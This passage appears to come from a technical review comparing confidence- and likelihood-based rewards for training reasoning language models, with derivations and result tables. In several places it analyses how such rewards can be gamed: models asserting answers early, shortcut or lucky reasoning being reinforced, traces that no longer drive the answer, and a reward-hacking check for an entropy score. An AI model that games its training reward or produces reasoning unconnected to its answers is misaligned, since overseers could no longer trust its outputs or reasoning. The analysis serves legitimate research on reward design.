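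Their remedy, in the last row, still trains the trace with the usual advantage but gives the decision token its own target. After a correct response, the target is full probability on the chosen label, and after a wrong response it is equal probability on every label. The equal split keeps the chosen label's probability from falling below the others, which would make the decision contradict the reasoning.

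These targets still leave the model somewhat overconfident. Suppose that traces of a certain kind lead to the right choice between "Safe" and "Unsafe" 80% of the time. The average target for the chosen label is then:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

More reliable traces still get higher targets, so the ranking can improve. AUROC was higher than with the plain correctness reward in all six moderation comparisons. But a developer who only wants better calibration may not need new training, because rescaling the ordinary model's scores using some labeled examples gave a lower error than the remedy alone in five of six comparisons. The researchers chose their best checkpoints on the test data, so all the trained models probably look somewhat better than they should.

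Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compare training methods on a wider range of tasks, but they don't score an answer span after a reasoning trace. For classification, they score the label's tokens relative to the other possible labels. For arithmetic and trivia, they ask the model whether its finished answer is correct and score "Yes" against "No". The averages for Qwen3-4B over seven tasks were:

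| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Of reinforcement learning and DPO, only DPO made confidence less reliable than the starting model's, and only by AUROC, although the paper's summary states that both did. Reinforcement learning left AUROC practically unchanged and slightly reduced calibration error, so its results were much worse than supervised fine-tuning's but no worse than the starting model's. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may be why further reinforcement learning changed so little.

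The difference between the two methods follows from what they reward. Suppose that an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model gives "Yes" a probability of $q$. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct verdict with 1, and supervised fine-tuning maximizes the log-probability of the correct verdict:

$$\text{RL: } pq + (1-p)(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{Supervised: } p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

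The first expression is linear in $q$, so it is highest at $q = 1$ if $p$ is above one half and at $q = 0$ if $p$ is below. The second is highest at $q = p$, which is perfect calibration.

Xie and colleagues sorted answers to trivia questions into ten groups by confidence. The reinforcement-trained model's average confidence was 0.01 in a group that was right 44% of the time, and 0.96 in the next group, which was right 67% of the time. In groups with similar accuracy, the fine-tuned model's average confidence was 0.46 and 0.64. So reinforcement learning had taught the model to indicate whether an answer was more likely right than wrong, but little about how likely it was to be right.

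A label-free reward lacks even that threshold. Suppose that after a reasoning trace, the model gives two candidate answers probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, and the reward is the probability of the answer it writes. The expected reward is then $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. This is lowest at $q = 1/2$ and rises as $q$ moves toward 0 or 1, so training pushes the model toward the answer it already prefers, whether or not that answer is right.

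### What could limit early commitment?

A frozen scorer stops the model from raising its reward just by becoming more certain of its answer tokens. It doesn't stop the model from committing to an answer early, because the untrained models in the Amazon study already assigned almost full confidence to borrowed conclusions. RLSF is better protected because it scores only responses generated before training. But if some of those ten responses commit early and get large confidence gaps, the reward model will learn to prefer them.

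RLSF's KL penalty should slow any such drift, but it is unlikely to correct a model's initial overconfidence. When Yaldiz and colleagues added a penalty with the same coefficient to ordinary reinforcement learning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's calibration error on CommonsenseQA fell only from 0.244 to 0.231.

Ranking responses to the same question by confidence removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions, but it still ranks early guesses against careful attempts. Ranking also discards the size of the difference in confidence, so 0.999 against 0.998 counts as much as 0.9 against 0.2. Ignoring near-ties would remove some noise, but it wouldn't help when the early guess scores much higher than the careful attempt.

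Adding a correctness reward is the most direct protection. In the example above, asserting the answer early lowers accuracy by 0.40 and raises confidence by 0.049. If the reward is correctness plus $w$ times confidence, asserting early raises the reward only when $w$ is above about 8. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) includes a correctness reward to keep the model from earning its confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. *Confidence Before Answering* also trains confidence and correctness together.

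This requires reference answers, so the method is no longer label-free. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same distinction between rewards based only on certainty and methods that use certainty alongside a correctness check. The correctness term also offers no protection when every response to a hard question is wrong, because it cancels within the group. Confidence alone then determines the update, and an early guess can still be reinforced.

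## What changes when the answer scored is known to be correct?

A program can replace the model's own answer with the known correct one and compute the probability the model gives it after the reasoning trace. A trace that settles on a wrong answer then gets a low score, even if the model is confident in that answer. This probability is therefore a much safer reward than answer confidence, and in several experiments, models trained with it did about as well as models trained by checking their answers. The method requires a correct answer for every training question, but not a program that can check the model's answers.

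### Swapping in the reference answer

The reward for a trace $r$ is $P(a^* \mid x, r)$, where $a^*$ is the reference answer. Computing it takes four steps:

1. The model writes a response as usual.
2. A program cuts the response just before the final answer.
3. It inserts the reference answer in place of the model's own.
4. The model processes the combined text once, and the program reads off the probability of each reference token.

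When the scored answer is known to be correct, implicit answer conditioning improves the reward, because the more strongly the model copies the conclusion of its reasoning, the larger the penalty for a wrong conclusion.

In the earlier example of early commitment, the average reward is now roughly the chance of being right times the answer confidence. That is $0.70 \times 0.95$, or 0.665, for a careful trace and $0.30 \times 0.999$, or 0.300, for an early assertion. If a fraction $q$ of responses assert the answer first, then:

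$$\text{average reward} = 0.665 - 0.365\,q$$

With answer confidence as the reward, the coefficient of $q$ was +0.049, so training favored the assertions. Both rewards are the probability of an answer given the trace. The reference version is sounder because the model can't change which answer is scored, whereas methods such as RLSF score whatever answer the model wrote. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* makes a similar point but warns that a single reference may cover only some of the acceptable answers.

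### VeriFree uses the probability itself

VeriFree, a method by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, needs no verifier. They designed it for subjects such as law and chemistry, where it is hard to write a program that checks answers and a second language model usually acts as judge instead. If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's expected reward is the same as if exact matches earned 1 and all other answers 0, but its rewards are less noisy.

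Step 2 is difficult because a tokenizer may merge the last character of the trace with the first character of the answer. VeriFree puts the answer after an opening tag and splits the text just before the tag's closing bracket, where the tokens always divide the same way. Splitting after the bracket made training unstable.

The researchers trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, VeriFree did about as well as training with a judge model:

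| Model size | No training | Judge model | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

For the largest model, accuracy and the average probability of the reference answer had a correlation of 0.82 over training. This is weak evidence that the score measures reasoning ability, since any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

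VeriFree penalizes a trace that leads to "1.6" when the reference answer is "8/5". This seems to do little harm in mathematics, where adding equivalent answers to the training data improved accuracy only slightly. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, instead keep the model's own answer in the text and measure how likely the model is to produce the reference answer after it, so an equivalent answer can still earn a high reward.

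### Product, mean or logarithm

A reference answer usually has several tokens, and there is more than one way to combine their probabilities. Suppose the reference is 24, each digit is a token, and three traces conclude 24, 22 and 57. With made-up probabilities, the rewards are:

| Trace concludes | Probabilities of "2" and "4" | Product | Mean | Log of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
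| 22 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −4.6 |
| 57 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.16 | −5.8 |

All three methods rank the correct trace first but score the wrong ones differently. The product, which VeriFree uses, gives both wrong traces a score near zero. The mean gives 22 half credit because it shares a digit with the right answer.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, chose the mean of the token probabilities over their product because a single unlikely token can change the product too much. In their example, raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, with the other two at 0.7 and 0.9, multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. This matters most for longer answers, where the wording is likely to include at least one surprising token.

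Training with the product instead of the mean lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on the Minerva mathematics benchmark. Both scores with the product are lower than the untrained model's. The product probably failed because of the longer answers in the data, since the same paper's run of VeriFree, which uses only short answers, reached 47.6% and 49.0%.

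To reward only what the reasoning adds, RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no trace, and sets negative results to zero. But this baseline is the same for every response to a question, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. In group-relative training, any benefit must therefore come from setting negative results to zero or from a change in which questions RLPR keeps, because it drops those whose rewards vary little. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 2.7 points lower on TheoremQA and 2.4 points lower on Minerva.

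### How well does RLPR work?

Yu, Ji and colleagues trained three models on questions from many subjects, leaving out mathematics, and compared RLPR with a reward from a rule-based answer checker. The figures are average accuracies over seven benchmarks, three of them in mathematics:

| Model | No training | Rule-based checker | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.0% |
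| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.9% | 52.6% | 53.6% |

For Qwen, RLPR also beat General Reasoner, which uses a trained judge model (52.0%), and the researchers' run of VeriFree (49.4%). But RLPR's lead over the rule-based checker may not come from its reward. Without the filter that drops questions whose responses get similar rewards, RLPR scored 52.5% on TheoremQA and 55.1% on Minerva, close to the checker's 52.2% and 54.9%. It is safer to conclude that the probability reward works about as well as the checker on Qwen, without hand-written rules.

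The researchers also tested directly whether correct answers get a higher probability reward than wrong ones. They sampled eight responses per question, had people judge them, and kept 50 mathematics questions and 50 general questions that had both right and wrong responses. They computed AUROC within each question. The rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, where it often rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. General Reasoner's judge scored 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on general questions. The probability reward beat the judge on both sets, even when computed by a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

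These AUROCs aren't comparable with those for label-free scores, because the reward is computed using the right answer. They measure how well the reward separates responses that agree with the reference from those that don't, which is easier than determining correctness without the reference. The reward did avoid a weakness of trace confidence, since its average correlation within a question was only −0.06 with response length and 0.06 with entropy.

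On mathematics, where a checker already works well, adding the probability reward raised the score on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered the score on Minerva from 50.0% to 49.0%.

### GeneralThinker adds credit for individual tokens

*GeneralThinker* uses the log-probability of the reference answer and then adjusts the advantage of each reasoning token. Its experiments include a useful comparison of the rewards alone, because every version used the same 21,204 training examples:

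| Reward | Mathematics and science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Answer matches the reference | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability of the reference | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Log-probability with token adjustments | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The log-probability reward tied with answer matching on mathematics and science and scored nearly two points higher on general knowledge. The token adjustments helped only when the method limited them, and without limits they lowered the general score to 34.3%. The full method clips extreme adjustments and prevents any adjustment from reversing the sign of a response's advantage. At the best setting, each token's advantage stays within 10% of the response's.

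The improvement from token adjustments is less certain than it looks from the averages. More than half of the gain on mathematics and science comes from AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%, or four more problems out of 40. The adjustments may also favor wording that gives the answer away over steps that help derive it, because they compare each token's likelihood with and without the answer in the prompt.

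### Which version works everywhere?

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It covers two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters, trained on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers, NuminaProof contains proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long answers.

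The table gives results for Qwen on MATH. Greedy accuracy is for responses in which the model always picks the most likely token, and sampled accuracy is for responses drawn at random from its distribution. Perplexity covers only the reference answer, and lower is better.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 |
| Correctness reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
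| Probability, as in VeriFree | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Mean token probability, as in RLPR | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no trace | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

All the rewards gave similar greedy accuracy. Across both models and both mathematics datasets, the four likelihood rewards beat the correctness reward in 14 of 16 comparisons, usually by a small margin. But sampled accuracy was 11 points lower after training with log-probability than with the correctness reward. This difference matters for anyone who plans to sample several responses and take a vote.

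The logarithm explains both the low perplexity and the low sampled accuracy. Raising the reference's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to a probability reward but 4.6 to a log-probability reward. Training on log-probability therefore discourages a model from ruling out an answer that might be right. It favors calibrated probabilities, while training on plain probability favors full confidence, as in the earlier comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Suppose that after traces of a certain kind, one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%. With greedy decoding, a calibrated model and a fully confident one are both right 70% of the time. With sampling, the confident model is still right 70% of the time, but the calibrated model is right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, of the time.

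Zhou, Liu and colleagues raised the concern that log-probability methods could teach a model to ignore its own reasoning, because they train it to write the reference answer with full weight after every trace, even one that ends "a total of 7 apples" when the answer is 6. VeriFree therefore gives the answer less weight after a poor trace. In the comparison, the log-probability reward gave the answer full weight, and greedy accuracy didn't suffer.

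Training on the plain probability stalls when answers are long, because the probability is practically zero. Before training, Qwen's average log-probability per token on NuminaProof was about −1.18. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-103}$. Even if one trace makes the proof a thousand times as likely as another does, both rewards round to zero and the update has almost no effect. The log-probabilities would differ by 6.9, which is easily enough to train on.

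| Training on NuminaProof (Qwen) | Perplexity | Trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean token probability | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no trace | 2.77 | 5 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. This is true if one values low perplexity on short answers and uses greedy decoding. On long answers, mean token probability, the reward RLPR uses, was a close second, with perplexity within 0.03 of log-probability's for both models and both datasets.

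### The disappearing trace

The claim that the log-probability reward "performs well" also needs qualifying for long answers, because the reward matched supervised fine-tuning only after the model had stopped reasoning and its trace had shrunk to five formatting tokens. On the mathematics problems, traces also became shorter at first but recovered their length later in training.

The initial drop plausibly occurred because, within a problem, longer traces tended to make the reference answer less likely. The researchers found this pattern by sampling 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems from the untrained models. On NuminaProof, the pattern disappeared when they pooled traces from different problems, but training compares traces for the same problem. The untrained model also assigned the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after a trace of its own.

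Attempts to preserve the reasoning didn't make it useful. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short traces kept traces longer but gave worse results. Training the model beforehand to predict answers after its own traces kept the traces at about 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity was no better than with supervised fine-tuning. This may be because a long answer gives the model enough room to work things out as it writes.

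Longer training may help. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduced a related method, JEPO, which averages the probability of the reference answer over several traces before taking the logarithm. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, JEPO eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers in that paper's experiments, which ran about ten times as long as their own and used larger batches. Their own results are therefore good evidence that training a model this way to reason on long answers takes a lot of compute, but not that it is impossible.

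### Right answers from wrong arguments

Scoring the reference answer can still reward bad reasoning that happens to reach it. In the problem about the discounted shirt, a trace could argue that shops usually take $10 off, so a $40 shirt must have cost $50. That argument would make the reference answer about as likely as a correct derivation would, so training would reinforce the argument.

Rewards for correct answers have the same weakness. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) found in one experiment that lucky guesses received about the same reward as sound solutions, even when the reward came from models trained to score individual reasoning steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined recent frontier models on difficult science and mathematics problems and classed 8.2% to 44.1% of their correct answers, depending on the model, as products of shortcuts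 such as guessing, enumeration or numerical search.

Those rates are rough and probably overstate how often the argument was wrong. The automatic judge found only 61% of the solutions that experts had flagged, and the published rates imply that about a third of its flags were false alarms. Some shortcuts are also logically sound. One model found six consecutive primes with a given product by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. Multiplying the primes proves the answer is correct, even though the problem's author expected a derivation.

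Training can also leave a model with traces that it doesn't use. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. They cut each trace short at successive points and compared the probability of the answer at each point with its probability after the full trace. By this measure, the trace's influence fell during training on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle and ended close to zero on 18. Where traces ended up with little influence and little information, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better.

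A reference-likelihood reward probably has this problem too. If early assertions in the example above were right 70% of the time, as often as careful traces, they would earn 0.699 on average, compared with 0.665 for careful traces. Training would then favor dropping the reasoning, although it would no longer favor wrong answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues reduced the problem by adding rewards for traces that influence the answer and for traces that let another model work out the answer without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the traces improved on both measures.

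## Do scores that use selected parts of the trace work better?

Several scores that use selected parts of the trace beat simpler scores or rewards, usually by a few percentage points. But the tests rarely show that the selection causes the improvement, and only one of the seven papers discussed here compares its score with both plain answer confidence and plain trace confidence. Combining a trace score with an answer score doesn't solve the main problem either, because a fluent wrong response can score high on both.

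### Tokens that the answer depends on

Li and colleagues estimate the marginal answer probability from what they call an attention chain. A model's attention weights indicate how much it draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. A program uses these weights to work backward from the answer:

1. For each answer token, it takes the 16 sets of attention weights that are most concentrated on a few tokens.
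2. It combines them and picks up to three earlier tokens with the largest totals.
3. It repeats the search from the tokens it has just picked, until it finds no new ones in the trace.
4. It keeps at most ten of the tokens it found, choosing those whose output scores most resemble the answer's.

In the response about Jane's apples, the chain might run from the "2" in the box to the "2" in "so 2 are left", and from there to "half". If $c$ is the chain and $a$ is the answer, the estimate is:

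$$\tilde{P}(a \mid x) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{S}} P(a, c \mid x)$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the chain as written, plus versions that replace one token with an alternative whose probability is above 0.01. There are about seven versions on average. This is a very local approximation, because it leaves out every trace that reaches the same answer by a different route.

Calibration also improves without the sum over alternatives. On MATH, multiplying the probabilities of the answer and the chain as written gave an average calibration error of 0.216, compared with 0.481 for the averaged answer probability. Adding the alternatives raised the error to 0.258 but also raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.695. The same happened on the other two datasets. As with the averaged response probability, the error is probably lower because the values are less extreme. For example, ten probabilities of 0.95 multiply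 to 0.60.

Tracing attention helped a little. Choosing the ten tokens only by their similarity to the answer lowered AUROC for three small models by one to two points on each dataset. Limiting the chain to ten tokens removes most of the advantage that multiplied scores get from short responses. That may be one reason the estimate ranks answers less well on MATH than the multiplied probability of the whole response does.

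Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, let the model choose the tokens. After answering, the model extracts key words from each reasoning step and rates their importance to the answer from 1 to 10. If key word $j$ has probability $p_j$ and importance $t_j$, the score is:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j t_j\, p_j}{\sum_j t_j}$$

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B on five datasets of arithmetic and multi-step factual questions. The score had a higher AUROC than the average token probability of the answer in all ten model-dataset pairs, by about 0.07 on average. The baseline AUROCs were low, between 0.515 and 0.583, and the score's best was 0.666.

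The improvement may come mostly from key words that cover the first mention of the answer in the trace. Scoring only that first mention would test this, and it would take much less compute than having the model extract and rate key words.

Choosing key words doesn't protect against fluent mistakes. In the discounted shirt example, the numbers in the wrong response have probabilities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.97, which average about 0.92 with equal importance ratings. The numbers in the response that corrects itself have the same first three probabilities, followed by 0.40, 0.60 and 0.97, for an average of 0.78. The score no longer penalizes the word "wait", but the wrong response still ranks first. If the model gave the abandoned numbers no weight, the corrected response would score even lower, at 0.66.

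### The last steps

Earlier evidence suggested that confidence near the end of a response is more informative than confidence near the beginning. Ghasemabadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Gut*, build a reward on the last $k$ reasoning steps, with later steps counting more. If $c_l$ is the confidence of the $l$-th of these steps, then:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, c_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}, \qquad \text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 + C^4 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 1 - 10\,C^4 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

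The paper defines step confidence as an average log-probability, but the reward makes sense only if $C$ runs from 0 to 1. At $C = 0.95$, the reward is then 1.8 for a right answer and −7.1 for a wrong one.

Suppose responses of a certain kind are right with probability $p$. Their expected reward is $1 + (11p - 10)\,C^4$, so a higher confidence $C$ raises it only if $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. Below that, the expected reward is highest when confidence is as low as possible. This teaches the model to be cautious, but not to distinguish a 30% chance of being right from an 80% chance.

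The trained model then searches for a solution. It writes several candidates for the next step and continues from the one that scores best on confidence and on how many new words it introduces. A confidence-weighted vote picks the final answer. The researchers compared four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 2024 AIME, all using the same search with 32 paths:

| Training | Accuracy |
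|---|---|
| None | 54.5% |
| Correctness reward | 54.9% |
| Confidence reward without the penalty for wrong answers | 54.0% |
| Full confidence reward | 58.9% |

The penalty for confident mistakes seems to be the part that matters, which makes sense because no other part opposes overconfidence. But the lead over the correctness reward is just over one problem out of 30. All four versions score the last steps of the trace, so the comparison also can't show that those were the right steps to score. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 32 paths, the method did no better than a majority vote (71.7% versus 72.2%), though it used half the cache memory.

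The reward also favors the least confident response when all the responses to a question are wrong, which is the weakness ConfClip's limit was meant to fix. Ghasemabadi and colleagues trained on only 817 problems at a low learning rate, which may have been too little training for the weakness to do visible damage.

### Tokens ranked by certainty

The Intuitor runs that collapsed used average self-certainty as the reward. Lu and colleagues tested whether some tokens contributed more to the collapse than others. They sorted the tokens of each response from most to least certain and rewarded the average self-certainty of a single band. Rewarding the most certain 10% produced fast early gains and a steep later decline. Rewarding the least certain 10% preserved more of the gains, and accuracy on MATH ended at about 60%.

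Their own method, selective internal feedback (SIF), compares responses across the whole ranking:

1. It sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty and places ten windows of 100 tokens along the sorted list, from the most certain tokens to the least.
2. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. A response earns 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others in its group, and 0 otherwise.
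4. Responses shorter than 550 tokens don't count, and neither do groups in which every response earns the same reward.

A very high score in one part of the ranking is therefore not enough to win. The table shows average accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks after training on MATH. The Intuitor figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, and the SIF figures come from the last checkpoint.

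| Model | No training | Intuitor | SIF | Majority answer | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

SIF avoided the collapse and beat Intuitor on all three models. It also beat training with reference answers on both Qwen models, which is surprising because a label-free reward only estimates which responses are right. A single pass through MATH may have been too short for the reference-answer runs. Excluding short responses may also have helped SIF for reasons that have little to do with confidence.

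To check the effect of length, the researchers added the 550-token minimum to Intuitor, which raised its final MATH accuracy only from 62.7% to 65.2%, compared with 72.7% for SIF. So the minimum alone doesn't explain SIF's higher accuracy. Length can still affect the windows at the two ends, since the 100 most certain tokens of a 3,000-token response are more extreme than those of a 600-token response.

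It is harder to tell how much the windows contribute. When Lu and colleagues replaced them with a comparison of average self-certainty and dropped the minimum length, accuracy on five benchmarks fell only from 47.2% to 46.8%, compared with 42.7% for Intuitor. But this variant is almost the same as the top-two reward that collapsed in the longer MATH run, because in a group of eight, only the top two responses can beat three quarters of the other seven.

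The test of the windows lasted 40 updates, probably too few for a collapse to develop. On MATH, the top-two reward had already fallen to 65.5% after 40 updates, while SIF was at 76.4%. This is decent evidence that SIF's additions delay or prevent collapse. However, no run combined the top-two reward with the minimum length, so the minimum length, rather than the windows, may explain some of the difference.

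### Falls in entropy

A response that works through a difficulty may become uncertain and then settle. Average entropy counts the uncertain stretch against it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward the settling instead. For a trace of $T$ tokens with entropies $H_1, \dots, H_T$, their score is:

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{1}{\log(T+1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - 0.01,\; 0)$$

The reward is 1 plus 0.3 times this score for a correct response, up to a maximum of 1.5, and 0.1 for a wrong one. The method therefore needs reference answers. A second phase of training drops the entropy bonus and favors correct responses that are shorter than others to the same question.

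The motivation is that entropy falls more sharply in correct traces than in wrong ones. The evidence is one correct and one wrong trace for a single problem, plus average curves for responses to the 2024 AIME. The curves pool all the problems, so the correct traces come mostly from the easier ones. The researchers also stretched every trace to the same length before averaging. The pattern may be real, but the curves don't show that it holds between correct and wrong traces of similar length for the same problem.

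The score also rewards a trace for moving up and down a lot, whether or not it ends up more settled than it began. Ignoring the small 0.01 allowance, the total of all the falls minus the total of all the rises is $H_1 - H_T$, which is at most a few nats. The falls in a long trace add up to hundreds, so rises cancel nearly all of them. Rewarding this movement would help the shirt response that corrects itself, since "wait" marks a rise that later falls can follow. It also favors longer traces. If a trace doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and fluctuates as before, its score rises by about 82%.

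The same identity keeps the ratio of rises to falls near 1 in any long trace, which undermines one of the paper's checks for reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model exploiting the score would raise this ratio, and they found that it stayed near 1. They also report that entropy changed direction 40% fewer times per response than after ordinary training, but the responses were 42% shorter, so the rate per token was nearly the same.

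The code probably differs from the published description. After the first phase, a typical GSM8K trace had about 281 nats of rewarded falls over about 1,600 tokens. Under the published settings, that gives a score of 38 and a bonus of 11, far above the maximum of 0.5. Almost every correct response would then get the same reward, as in ordinary training. Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ instead of the logarithm would also put a typical response over the limit, so the change should make little difference, but in the experiments it reduced average accuracy from 68.4% to 53.3%.

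The usual way to handle length is to divide the score by $T$, which gives an average per token. This lowered accuracy further, to 48.6%, and made responses less than half as long. The method's success depends heavily on how it treats length, so its results are weak evidence that falls in entropy matter in themselves.

Still, the accuracy results are encouraging. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 64.2% accuracy over five benchmarks with a correctness reward, 66.8% after the entropy phase and 68.4% after both phases. These figures are the best of four seeds. The full method averaged 66.1% over four runs with a standard deviation of 0.61, so no single run could be much above 67%. The 68.4% may therefore combine results from different runs.

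The paper also compares ERR+ with PEAR, an existing method that trains for trace confidence by penalizing average entropy in the trace. Four models averaged 76.6% without training, 74.8% after PEAR and 79.8% after ERR+. The difference was largest on hard problems. Qwen3-4B solved 56.7% of the 2024 AIME before training, 33.3% after PEAR and 60.0% after ERR+. These results fit the earlier point that uncertain tokens often mark useful steps, although PEAR also pushes responses to be shorter, which may have contributed to its lower scores.

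### One reward for the trace and one for the answer

*Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces COMPASS, a method that rewards both the trace and the answer without needing reference answers. The answer reward is based on agreement between responses, not on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. COMPASS samples 64 responses and takes a weighted vote, in which a response counts for more if the probability gap between its two most likely tokens stays steady. Responses that match the winning answer get a reward close to 1, and the others get 0.

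The trace reward averages the same gap, $d_t$, with more weight on uncertain tokens:

$$R_{\text{path}} = \sum_t w_t\, d_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{H_t}}{\sum_j e^{H_j}}$$

This weighting is less selective than it seems. Suppose again that 5% of a trace's tokens have an entropy of 1.5 and the rest are near zero. Each uncertain token gets about 4.5 times the weight of any other token, but together the uncertain tokens account for only 19% of the total weight. The reward is therefore mostly ordinary trace confidence, and like trace confidence, it is highest when every token is certain.

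The table compares COMPASS with an unweighted majority-answer reward. Each model trained on the benchmark's own questions, without seeing the answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.7% → 3.5% | 19.2% → 20.1% | 27.8% → 28.7% | 24.0% → 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 15.8% → 18.3% | 47.4% → 48.6% | 72.4% → 73.1% | 26.1% → 29.3% |
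| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.0% → 23.5% | 50.2% → 53.2% | 76.6% → 76.9% | 31.1% → 31.7% |

COMPASS did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 3.5 points. It did worse with the small Llama model on AIME. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of knowledge, which would mean that its uncertain moments are signs of confusion. The difference was one problem out of 30, so it may also be chance.

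The researchers removed the parts one after another on AIME, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model, to see what each adds. Each removal lowered the curve, and the weighting of votes mattered most. That is odd, because the weights barely differ. In their example, two answers get three votes each, with weighted totals of 2.455 for the right answer and 2.414 for the wrong one. The weights can break a tie but would seldom overturn a clear majority. Near-ties may be common on AIME, though, because a small model's answers vary a lot there.

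A third part of the method lowers the answer reward when the most confident response disagrees with the vote. In the example, this multiplies the reward by 0.98. The factor is the same for every response in the group, so if the answer reward were the only reward, dividing by the group's spread would cancel the factor.

As training makes the model more consistent, the balance shifts from the answer reward toward the trace reward. When every response to a question gives the same answer, the answer reward cancels out and the model trains on trace confidence alone, even if that answer is wrong.

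Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, try to tie the two parts together. They want a model to be confident in its answer only if its reasoning supports that answer. In one of their examples, a model picks the right animal, a swallow, with near-perfect confidence, but its reasoning includes the claim that bats lay eggs. A second language model acts as judge and gives the reasoning a support score $Q$ between 0 and 1, without seeing the correct answer. With $C$ for answer confidence and $A$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

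$$R = A\,(1 + \lambda T) - \gamma\,(1 - A)\,C - \beta \max(C - Q,\, 0)$$

The score $T$ is high when $C$ and $Q$ are both high and close together. The last term penalizes confidence that exceeds the support, whether or not the answer is right.

The researchers trained three models on 200 multiple-choice questions from each of three datasets. Compared with a plain correctness reward, CoRA reduced the average gap between confidence and support in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy was higher in five of the nine and calibration error was lower in five, so the two rewards are about equal on these measures.

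The gap can shrink because confidence fell or because the judge rated the reasoning higher. For Gemma 2 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it shrank almost entirely because the judge rated the reasoning higher. As before, adding the calibration error to accuracy gives the implied mean confidence of an overconfident model.

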